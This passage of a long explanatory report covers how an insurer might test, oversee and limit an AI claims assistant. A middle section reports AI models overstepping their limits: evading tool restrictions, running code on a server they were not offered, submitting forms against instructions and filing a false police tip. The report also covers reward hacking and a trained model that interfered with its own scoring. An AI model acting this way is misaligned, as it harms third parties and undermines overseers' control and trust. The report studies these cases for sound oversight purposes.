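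To classify a new method, the insurer can ask whether it uses different data, affects different people or takes different kinds of action from the agreed method. Using the number plate as a ruler does none of these. Comparing invoices uses different data and affects the garage. Sending an email in the customer's name is harder to classify this way, because the assistant is already allowed to write to garages, and only someone who knows what counts as deception would object.

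A proposal lets the insurer benefit from a method before deciding whether to allow it. The assistant could report that two invoices from one garage seem to describe the same repair, or suggest a regular comparison, and leave the decision to a manager. But gathering evidence for a proposal can require using the method before anyone has approved it. To prove that the garage bills twice, the assistant would have to search the other customers' files. It should therefore propose the investigation on the evidence it already has, even if that makes the proposal less convincing.

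### Claude's workarounds in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models ran commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data, and evaded limits on one of their own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

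According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. In one, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a way to run the calculation directly on the university's server. It had been working towards that calculation, but the university had not offered its server for that purpose.

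Other cases had different causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the website than a decision to ignore the instructions. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the record as showing that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

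The police tip shows how hard it is to list conditions in advance. Whoever wrote the instructions had thought about the risks of web pages and forbidden two kinds of action. Any person given the same exercise would have known not to invent a witness statement in a murder case, so nobody wrote a rule against it.

Anthropic did not measure how often such actions occur, so the cases cannot show whether Claude is more or less prone to them than other models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* compares models on a related behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without properly doing the task. The security startup Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Several models from other developers had rates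 above 10%.

Gray Swan points out that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If the claims assistant met 100 a day and took 4.1% of them, it would cheat about four times a day. The real figure could be far higher or lower, since the scenarios do not involve insurance claims.

### How training can reward a workaround

Anthropic had explained its view of the cause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August after the earlier incidents. Much of a model's post-training takes place in training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some have faults that allow cheating, and some are impossible to solve without it. The company has found that these faulty environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

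Training rewards workarounds for the same reason it rewards guessing. Suppose a practice task is impossible as stated, and a workaround passes the automatic check half the time. If a pass scores one point, a model that tries the workaround averages 0.5 points, while one that stops and reports the problem scores zero. Over many such tasks, training strengthens the habit of looking for workarounds.

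A developer could reward the model for stopping, but the model might then give up on many tasks that it could sometimes solve. If stopping always earned 0.3 points, the model would do best to give up on any task where its chance of success was below 30%. The developer can avoid this by rewarding stopping only when the task is impossible, but must then know which tasks are. Anthropic chose a more direct remedy in its October report. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or fixing environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions.

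In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Two months earlier, the company had discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

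To test its explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. The resulting model had a strong tendency to pursue high scores. In simulated tests, it would attack other systems and interfere with its own scoring. The same model's behavior was much less extreme before this training, as was the behavior of several of Anthropic's public models.

This is good evidence that rewards for cheating can cause serious overreach in quite different situations. It is weaker evidence about the October cases, because Anthropic used a training run that concentrated the faults it normally tries to remove. The company does not consider cheating in training the only cause, and describes the role of cheating in the summer's incidents as a hypothesis.

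Businesses can create the same pressure without training anything. If the insurer tells its assistant to settle every claim and gives it no way to report that a claim cannot be settled, the assistant can finish its work only by bypassing whatever prevents settlement. Anthropic now advises outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent. The insurer cannot do this for every claim, but it can accept "I could not settle this, because the invoice is missing" as completed work.

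### What three developers' rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have written rules about what an agent should do when it reaches the limits of its task. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, relies mainly on Claude's judgement and explains the reasoning behind its guidance. Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, but also consider their underlying goals and unstated standards. If it meets an obstacle, it may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. It should also be wary of convenient reasons to think a restriction does not apply.

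Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time during long tasks, so under the constitution Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing with other work, or make choices that people can easily see and reverse. The best time to pause is just before an action that could destroy something.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more weight on agreement in advance. A September 2025 revision introduced a scope of autonomy, which covers the subgoals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. The scope must also include a time or condition after which the agent stops unless someone authorises it to continue. The agent needs new approval to go beyond the scope.

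Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets the strictest limits on finishing a task. A model should fail a task if completing it would break one of the code's rules, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Models must also not expand their own goals. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that they must stay within their authorised scope and respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. A business using the models can adjust much of their behaviour, but not these requirements.

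InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a Microsoft test scenario in which someone interrupts a model during a file transfer. The model should stop, and should not undo the completed steps on its own initiative. Suppose the insurer stops its assistant after 20 of 50 payments. Recalling those 20 might seem helpful, but it would be another action that nobody requested, and some customers may already have spent the money.

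In the case of the missing invoice, all three sets of rules would forbid the assistant to pose as the customer, let it report that the invoice is missing, and have it propose the comparison of invoices across customers before carrying it out. They differ mainly in who has to foresee the problem. OpenAI's approach depends on what the user and the agent agreed beforehand, so the scope can omit a condition that neither thought of. Anthropic's relies more on the model to recognise such conditions, which Claude failed to do with the police tip. Microsoft's rule tells a model how to handle a conflict, but the model has to notice the conflict first.

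Good rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the constitution, was among the models that evaded limits on their web tools. The agent that Chen and colleagues tested often recognised that a task was impossible but did not stop and report it properly. No comparable evidence exists yet for Microsoft's draft, because the company has not trained any model on it. A revised version should guide development from 2027.

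### When is it worth asking?

The cost of a question is easy to see, since someone has to stop work and answer it. Let c be that cost, q the chance that a new method breaks a condition the insurer cares about, and L the loss if it does. If the person who answers always recognises a bad method, asking is worthwhile when

q · L > c

For a single claim, this works much like the handover threshold, but one answer about a method covers every later claim. Suppose the assistant would compare invoices across customers for 400 claims a month. If these comparisons were improper, each would cost €50 in complaints and legal work, for a loss of €20,000 in the first month. If a manager and a lawyer need €300 worth of time to consider the method, the assistant should ask even if the chance of a violation is only 1.5%. Asking about each claim separately, at the €8 that a handover costs, would come to €3,200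 a month and probably produce the same answer 400 times.

Too many questions also make the answers worse. A manager who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row may stop reading them carefully. If the manager catches only a share r of the bad methods, asking is worthwhile when r · q · L is greater than c. If r falls from 1 to 0.2, the threshold in the invoice example rises from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the manager still approves four out of five bad methods. The insurer should therefore let the assistant use methods like the number-plate ruler without asking, as long as it records them and staff can reverse the decisions.

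The direct damage from overreach may be the smallest part of the loss. The police system flagged Claude's false tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. The Philadelphia police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic briefed the White House, notified every agency involved and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that American officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. For an insurer, the equivalent would be a regulator's inquiry after a single improper email.

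A more serious objection to asking is that people may reject the best ideas. If AlphaGo had needed a professional's approval for move 37, the professional might well have refused, since experts watching the game thought the move was a mistake. The manager who reviews the assistant's proposals should therefore decide only whether a method breaks a condition, such as honesty or data protection. A test should settle whether it works. A manager might find the number-plate ruler silly, but testing it on 200 old claims with known repair costs would show whether it is accurate.

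### More proposals than anyone can test

Tests take time too, and a system that only proposes methods can produce proposals faster than people can deal with them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) offers an early indication from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

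These are the scientists' own impressions, and Google, which sells AI, took part in the study. A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, because a scientist with time to test ten ideas can choose better ones from 30 good ideas than from only ten. The backlog had shrunk for a quarter of the scientists, so AI does not always produce ideas faster than people can test them.

How much it helps to have more ideas to choose from depends on how well someone can pick out the good ones before trying them. Kaddour and colleagues found that models' predictions about some code changes became more optimistic after the models were shown a tidy but faulty patch, and people may be no better at resisting a well-written proposal. If people choose no better than chance, the extra ideas only add reading time.

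Suppose the claims assistant proposes eight new methods a week and the insurer's staff can test five. The backlog grows by three a week, to 156 after a year. A better model that proposed 20 a week would add 15 to the backlog each week without increasing the number of methods tested. Faster tests would help the insurer more. It could require every proposal to include a prediction that staff can check against old claims in a few minutes, such as which 20 past repairs the number-plate ruler would have marked as too expensive. Staff could then discard the methods that fail and spend their time on the few that need a lawyer or a trial with real customers.

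## Checking that the system does its job

Before letting the assistant decide claims alone, the insurer has to test whether it can do the whole job. Testing one proposed method on old claims checks only a small part of that. The insurer also has to keep testing for as long as it uses the assistant.

### Writing down the job

Testing the system requires a more exact job description than an employer would give a recruit. The insurer's description should list the kinds of claim the assistant will receive, the decisions it may reach, the rules it must follow and the cases it must hand over. It should also say what counts as an error. For example, the insurer has to decide beforehand whether it is an error for the assistant to pay €410 when an experienced handler would have paid €400.

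Shaw argues that the goal should be fitness for purpose. Software can match its specification and still fail its users, because people leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. The insurer's rules may require an invoice for every claim, while its handlers routinely accept a bank statement if the builder has gone out of business. An assistant that followed the written rule would reject these claims, and a test based on the same rule would mark the rejections as correct.

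The best way to find such customs is to interview the people who do the work. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) worked with ten practitioners to build a test of purchasing and manufacturing tasks. Each practitioner had at least five years' experience with the business software. About 20 hours of interviews and 20 hours of reviewing early tasks produced 29 patterns of work, from which a program generated 300 tasks. A similar effort would take an insurer roughly one working week of expert time.

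They also point out that the parts of a test task can easily fail to match. A task consists of instructions, starting data, a correct solution and a grader, and if different people write these separately, the parts may describe slightly different jobs. For example, the insurer's grader might require two photographs for any repair over €500 when the assistant's instructions don't mention this. The assistant would then fail for breaking a rule it was never given. Rana and Ivanov avoid most such mismatches by generating all four parts from one specification, although an error in the specification would still affect them all.

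Across 12 combinations of models and ways of operating the software, agents followed every rule in 25.9% of trials and found the best possible solution in 17.4%. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, and some weaker models that lowered the averages. The type of failure is more informative than these averages. On harder tasks, the leading models broke explicit rules as well as making poorer trade-offs. A claims test should therefore check both the final payment and each rule separately.

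### Drawing cases from real work

Invented test cases tend to be tidier than real ones, so the insurer should draw its cases at random from recent claims, including those with missing pages and angry letters. Experienced handlers should decide these cases again to supply the expected answers, since some of the original decisions were wrong.

Staff who write the assistant's instructions will want examples to practise on, and these must be separate from the claims used to test it. If staff adjust the instructions until the assistant gets 300 particular claims right, its score on those claims is a poor guide to how well it will handle the next 300. The two sets should not share customers or garages either, because the assistant could do well on a familiar garage's invoices and badly on other garages'.

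### What 300 claims can prove

Suppose the assistant makes no errors in 300 randomly chosen claims. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An assistant with a 1% error rate has a 4.9% chance of handling 300 cases without an error, and one with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. This is what it means to say, after 300 cases without an error, that the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n cases without an error, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases.

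Even a few errors raise the limit considerably. The last column assumes that the assistant decides 100,000 claims a year alone.

| Errors in 300 claims | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Errors a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | about 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | about 2,100 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | about 3,500 |

A system with a perfect score on 300 claims could therefore still make about 1,000 wrong decisions a year. If each right decision saves €8 and each wrong one loses €200, as assumed earlier, the insurer would gain €592,000 a year despite those errors. Statistics cannot settle whether it should accept 1,000 wrongly treated customers for that money.

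The insurer should set its pass mark before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse a disappointing score. Under the earlier calculation, the error rate among the least certain claims the assistant decides alone can be up to 3.8%. For a sample of 300 such claims, a suitable pass mark is at most five errors, because an assistant exactly at the 3.8% limit would pass only 2.5% of the time.

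This test can also fail good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would pass 92% of the time, but one at 2%, still well within the limit, would pass only 44% of the time. With 1,000 claims and the same standard of proof, the second assistant would pass more than 90% of the time. A business that can run only a small test has to accept that it will reject some adequate systems.

Repeated attempts weaken the test. If the insurer tries ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, using new claims each time, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes by luck. The insurer should record every attempt and use fresh claims to retest any version that passes.

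### What the figures assume

The calculations assume that the insurer draws the sample at random from the claims the assistant will decide, that the marking is correct, and that neither the claims nor the assistant changes afterwards. They also treat each claim as a separate piece of evidence. If 50 of the 300 claims come from the same hailstorm, they resemble each other and so provide less evidence than 50 unrelated claims.

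Rare types of claim need their own sample. If 1% of claims concern heat pumps, a random sample of 300 contains three of them on average, and about one sample in 20 contains none. The assistant could get every heat pump claim wrong and raise its overall error rate by only one percentage point. To test it on heat pump claims to the same standard as on other claims, the insurer needs 300 of them. At 1,000 a year, these take nearly four months to arrive, and staff should decide heat pump claims until then.

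The insurer must not combine the two samples without weighting them, because heat pump claims are half of the combined sample but only 1% of the real work. Suppose the assistant makes 3 errors in 300 ordinary claims and 60 in 300 heat pump claims. The combined error rate is 63 in 600, or 10.5%, but the error rate across the insurer's real work is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%. The insurer needs both this overall rate and the 20% rate for heat pump claims, and the combined figure doesn't show either.

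Testing individual skills can also give a false impression of the whole job. If a claim takes 20 steps and the assistant gets each right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

To complete 99% of claims without an error, the system would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. This assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects them. If errors aren't independent, a system that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time could get every step right in anywhere from 80% of claims, if no two errors fall in the same claim, to 99%, if they always fall together. The insurer can avoid relying on either assumption by testing complete claims.

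### Who marks the test?

Experienced claims handlers are the obvious people to grade decisions, but they disagree with each other. Two of them should grade the same sample of claims separately, without knowing whether a colleague or the assistant made each decision. If they disagree on 5% of the claims, a measured error rate of 1% means little until they have agreed on the right decisions.

Automatic graders are cheaper but can be badly wrong. Rana and Ivanov cite evidence that an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in one customer service benchmark by doing nothing, because the grader accepted empty responses. When they checked their own grader, an agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and the known correct solutions received full marks on every task. They also flagged any result that appeared to beat the proven best solution, since it would point to a mistake in the test.

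An insurer can copy these checks and also compare its assistant with a program that pays every claim in full. If handlers would pay 90% of claims in full, this program is right 90% of the time without reading any of them. A score of 92% for the assistant is therefore only two percentage points better.

A language model can grade decisions that are too varied for a simple program to check. But when errors are rare, even a good grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the assistant makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the grader catches 70% of errors but also flags 2% of correct decisions. It flags 70 errors and 198 correct decisions, which gives an error rate of 2.7% when the true rate is 1%. The flags still help in choosing which decisions a person should review, but the person also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged decisions, which contain the other 30 errors.

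A model may also favour output from a copy of itself. Higher scores for that output don't prove favouritism, because it may really be better. To check, Kaddour and colleagues also had another company's model grade the patches, and it judged the same model's patches to be better. The insurer can likewise use two graders from different companies, and have a handler mark some of the decisions without knowing which model made them. A grader from another company reduces the risk of favouritism, but the two graders may still make the same mistakes.

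### Running alongside staff

Files on old claims may contain papers that arrived after the decision. A fairer test is to have the assistant process live claims while staff go on deciding them. It gets only the information a handler would have at that moment, and its decisions have no effect. Handlers should not see its answer before giving their own, or they may just agree with it.

Suppose the assistant and the handlers reach different decisions on 60 of 1,000 claims. A senior handler reviews these and sides with the handlers on 35 and with the assistant on 25. The other 940 also need checking, because the assistant and the handlers may both be wrong in the same way. If a review of 100 of those finds two errors, there are probably about 19 in the whole group. The assistant then has about 54 errors and the handlers about 44. The estimate of 19 is rough, since two errors in 100 are compatible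 with anything from 2 to 66 in the group. But the insurer now has an estimate of its own staff's error rate, about 4%, which most businesses never measure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering this kind of trial for devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* describes an August 2026 discussion paper that includes the option of running a device without letting its output affect a patient's care. Such evidence has been scarce even in medicine. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. Only 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing, which uses cases collected after the study begins, and 56 (8%) had been tested with a human working with the device. The documents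 are summaries and may omit some tests.

Running the assistant alongside staff, without acting on its decisions, cannot show how people will respond to them. Fraudsters may discover which photographs it accepts, and handlers who receive only the difficult claims may work more slowly. The insurer can learn about these effects only by acting on some of the assistant's decisions.

### Releasing it gradually

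Suppose a hidden fault makes 20% of the assistant's decisions wrong. If the insurer releases it on all of its roughly 2,000 claims a week, it will make about 400 wrong decisions in the first week, compared with about 20 if the insurer starts with 5% of claims. The insurer should choose the 5% at random, so that it can compare them fairly with the claims still going to staff, and write down beforehand what result would justify expanding to 20% of claims.

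This approach would probably have limited a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. Shaw recounts that on 19 July 2024 the company distributed an updated configuration file for its security software. A flaw in the file caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals, banks and airlines, and the damages were estimated at over $5 billion. CrowdStrike found the flaw within hours, but many computers needed a manual restart, so the disruption lasted for days.

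The software was not a learning system, but the reasoning behind the failure applies to one. According to Shaw's summary, the company said in its first analysis that it had validated the program in February, that the program had worked for months, and that this time it had released only data. Installing the new file on a few test machines would very likely have exposed the flaw, and releasing it to 1% of the computers first would have limited the damage to about 85,000 of them. An insurer could make the same mistake if it tested its assistant thoroughly, then replaced the policy document the assistant reads without testing again because the model had not changed.

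### Sampling decisions and watching for drift

A test result becomes less reliable over time because customers, prices and products change. A gradual change in the cases, or in the system's performance on them, is called drift. Complaints are a poor way to detect drift because few customers report being overpaid. The insurer needs to keep reviewing a random sample of the assistant's decisions, including those it made with high confidence.

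Suppose handlers review 100 decisions a week and count the errors every four weeks. At the assistant's normal error rate of 1%, they should find about four errors in 400 decisions. The insurer decides to investigate if there are nine or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 2% of the four-week periods, or roughly once every four years. If the error rate rises to 3%, a full four-week period at the new rate has an 85% chance of producing at least nine errors.

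In those four weeks, however, the assistant makes about 230 wrong decisions. Reviewing more claims would reveal the problem sooner but cost more. The insurer can also watch figures that need no review, such as the share of claims the assistant hands over, its average confidence and the mix of claim types. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to review extra claims that week, though it does not prove that the assistant is making more errors.

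All of this depends on people who can recognise a wrong decision. Shaw mentions that Ford tried to replace people with AI, found that it had lost critical knowledge, and is now trying to hire back senior engineers. Tests of the AI's output would probably not have prevented this, because they cover only the tasks someone thought to include, and nobody had written down some of what the engineers knew. The loss may go unnoticed until an unusual problem arises and nobody knows what to do.

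The insurer would face a similar problem if it let its experienced handlers go after a successful trial. The assistant's scores would not fall when they left, but in a few years there might be nobody who could tell whether a decision was right. As a precaution, the insurer could keep sending a random share of ordinary claims to staff. This would cost €8 a claim in the earlier example, but it would preserve the staff's skills and give the insurer human decisions to compare with the assistant's.

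### Retesting after updates

After updating the model, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same claims and compare individual decisions as well as totals. If the old version gets 290 of 300 claims right and the new one 293, the new version may have fixed seven errors and introduced four. The insurer should examine those four closely, particularly if they are all of one kind. Sheng and Lu found many such new errors in models whose average accuracy had improved.

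The insurer can detect unannounced changes to a rented model by having the assistant process the same 50 old claims every week. The insurer first needs to run these claims several times on one version to learn how much the answers vary by chance. If the answers later change by more than that, the insurer should run the full test again.

American regulators have worked out a more formal procedure for medical devices that learn. Normally a manufacturer needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages frequent improvements. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

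- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a device on more scans of the same type, but could not normally use a plan to extend the device to a different disease. The plan does not cover an update that misses its pass mark. A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside its plan would generally be selling the device illegally. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

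The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original guards against a slow decline. If each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could make the system five points worse even though each passed the comparison with the previous version.

Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Their protocol also required them to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

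The insurer could write a similar plan for its assistant. The plan might allow new versions of the same model and corrections to the instructions, provided the assistant makes no more than five errors in 300 new borderline claims and does no worse than before on heat pumps. Any other change, such as raising the €1,000 limit, would count as a new job and have to go through the whole process again.

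Change control plans work best when the manufacturer controls the changes, but many newer devices run on another company's model, which that company may update at any time. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring that model as well as the device. The discussion paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026 and has not adopted these ideas as policy.

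### What European law adds

Under the European Union's AI Act, the written description of a system's job largely determines whether the system counts as high-risk and what its provider has to test. The Act calls this job the system's "intended purpose" and defines it as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

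Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a company with its own branded chatbot is a provider under the transparency rules. The insurer is therefore probably both provider and deployer of its assistant, even though it rents the underlying model. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also covers providers based outside the EU that supply systems there.

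Most of the Act's rules on testing apply only to high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. An assistant that settles small claims for phones and car doors is probably not high-risk. If the insurer later used it to price health insurance, that new intended purpose would make it high-risk.

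Providers must test a high-risk system before use, against measures and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. They must also manage risks, keep technical records, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that deployers must ensure that the people overseeing the system are competent.

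These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them shortly before then. The dates below come from the amended law as published on EUR-Lex, and from Data Protection Report and Legal 500.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
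| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An insurer with an older pricing system would therefore have to check whether each major update ends the exemption, and the amended law does not specify whether replacing the underlying model would do so.

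The amendments also give businesses a right to some of the information they need for testing. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under the text published in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the insurer should look for such a clause before signing a contract.

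Another new article is relevant to checking for discrimination when customers' ethnicity is unknown. It lets providers and deployers process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect or correct certain harmful biases, provided that no other data would do and that they protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. It does not require them to check for these biases.

The Act doesn't set a general maximum error rate. A provider of a high-risk system has to choose its own threshold and be able to defend it, so it has to calculate errors and costs just as the insurer must for its claims assistant.

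## Keeping the system within its intended bounds

Performance tests measure how well the assistant does its job. The insurer also needs to know that the assistant will not do certain other things, such as open medical files or help a customer forge an invoice, and tests are much less informative about this. One convincing forgery proves that the assistant can forge invoices, but a failed attempt shows only that it failed with a particular set of instructions, tools and time limits.

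### What a failed test leaves open

A tester can miss a forbidden skill by chance. Suppose the assistant produces a convincing forgery in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing none. More attempts reduce this risk, but they do not help if the skill appears only under instructions the tester didn't try. The insurer can draw its performance tests from real claims, but to test for a forbidden skill it has to guess what a customer's request, a new tool or an update might bring out.

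Elicitation means trying to bring out a system's best performance through better instructions, more tools, more computing time or further training. It can change scores a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with more.

*ReCreate* (2026) compares five agents that all ran on GPT-4o but had different instructions, tools and procedures. Out of 300 software tasks, the best agent solved 147, and at least one of the five solved 184. All five solved only 52. Someone who had tested only the best agent would have recorded 153 failures, although the same model could solve 37 of those tasks in another setup. (Some of the 37 may be luck, since a second run of the best agent might also have solved a few.)

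In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured the effect on newer models. They gave models far more tokens than testers often allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains for six models, in percentage points. The gains in the two columns overlap, so they can't be added to get a total.

| Benchmark | Gain from more tokens | Gain from repeated submissions |
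|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The effect of extra tokens depends heavily on the task and on how high the usual limit is, and it varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. On a separate set of security tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per attempt, so even their scores at that budget understate what they can do.

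The gains from repeated submissions are based on the best answer a model gave, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. This measure overstates how well the model would do at a job, where someone would have to pick out the right answer. It is better suited to a forbidden skill, where one success may be enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. A forger who can see which invoices the insurer pays gets similar feedback.

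A stronger test of whether a model lacks a skill is to train it in that skill and measure how much training it needs. If the model learns the skill from a handful of examples, it probably had the skill already. Researchers use this test to check whether they have really removed a skill. Removing a skill is one of three ways to limit a system. The others are training the system not to use the skill and withholding the means to use it.

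### Removing a skill by filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a skill by leaving the relevant text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured indirectly with fairly harmless questions on neighbouring topics. They had a language model compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main collection. In the stricter version, they deleted all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and let nearly half of them back in.

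The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than guessing on the weapons-related questions. Their overall performance on unrelated subjects did not drop. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

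A model's ignorance was hard to measure because a model can pass a test by using a shortcut. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, which had four options per question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Filtering also has a gap, because the filtered models used the answer well when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. A claims assistant that reads documents all day, or can search the web, may find what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, filtering could not remove an assistant's tendency to pose as the customer.

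The filter inevitably removes some useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. One response is to filter smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Removing words and phrases still led the model to lose a little knowledge of biology, which overlaps with medicine.

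Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models to decline medical questions. The model that had never seen the medical words declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it did not decline noticeably more of the other questions. A system can therefore learn to decline questions on a subject it knows almost nothing about.

### Why unlearned skills return

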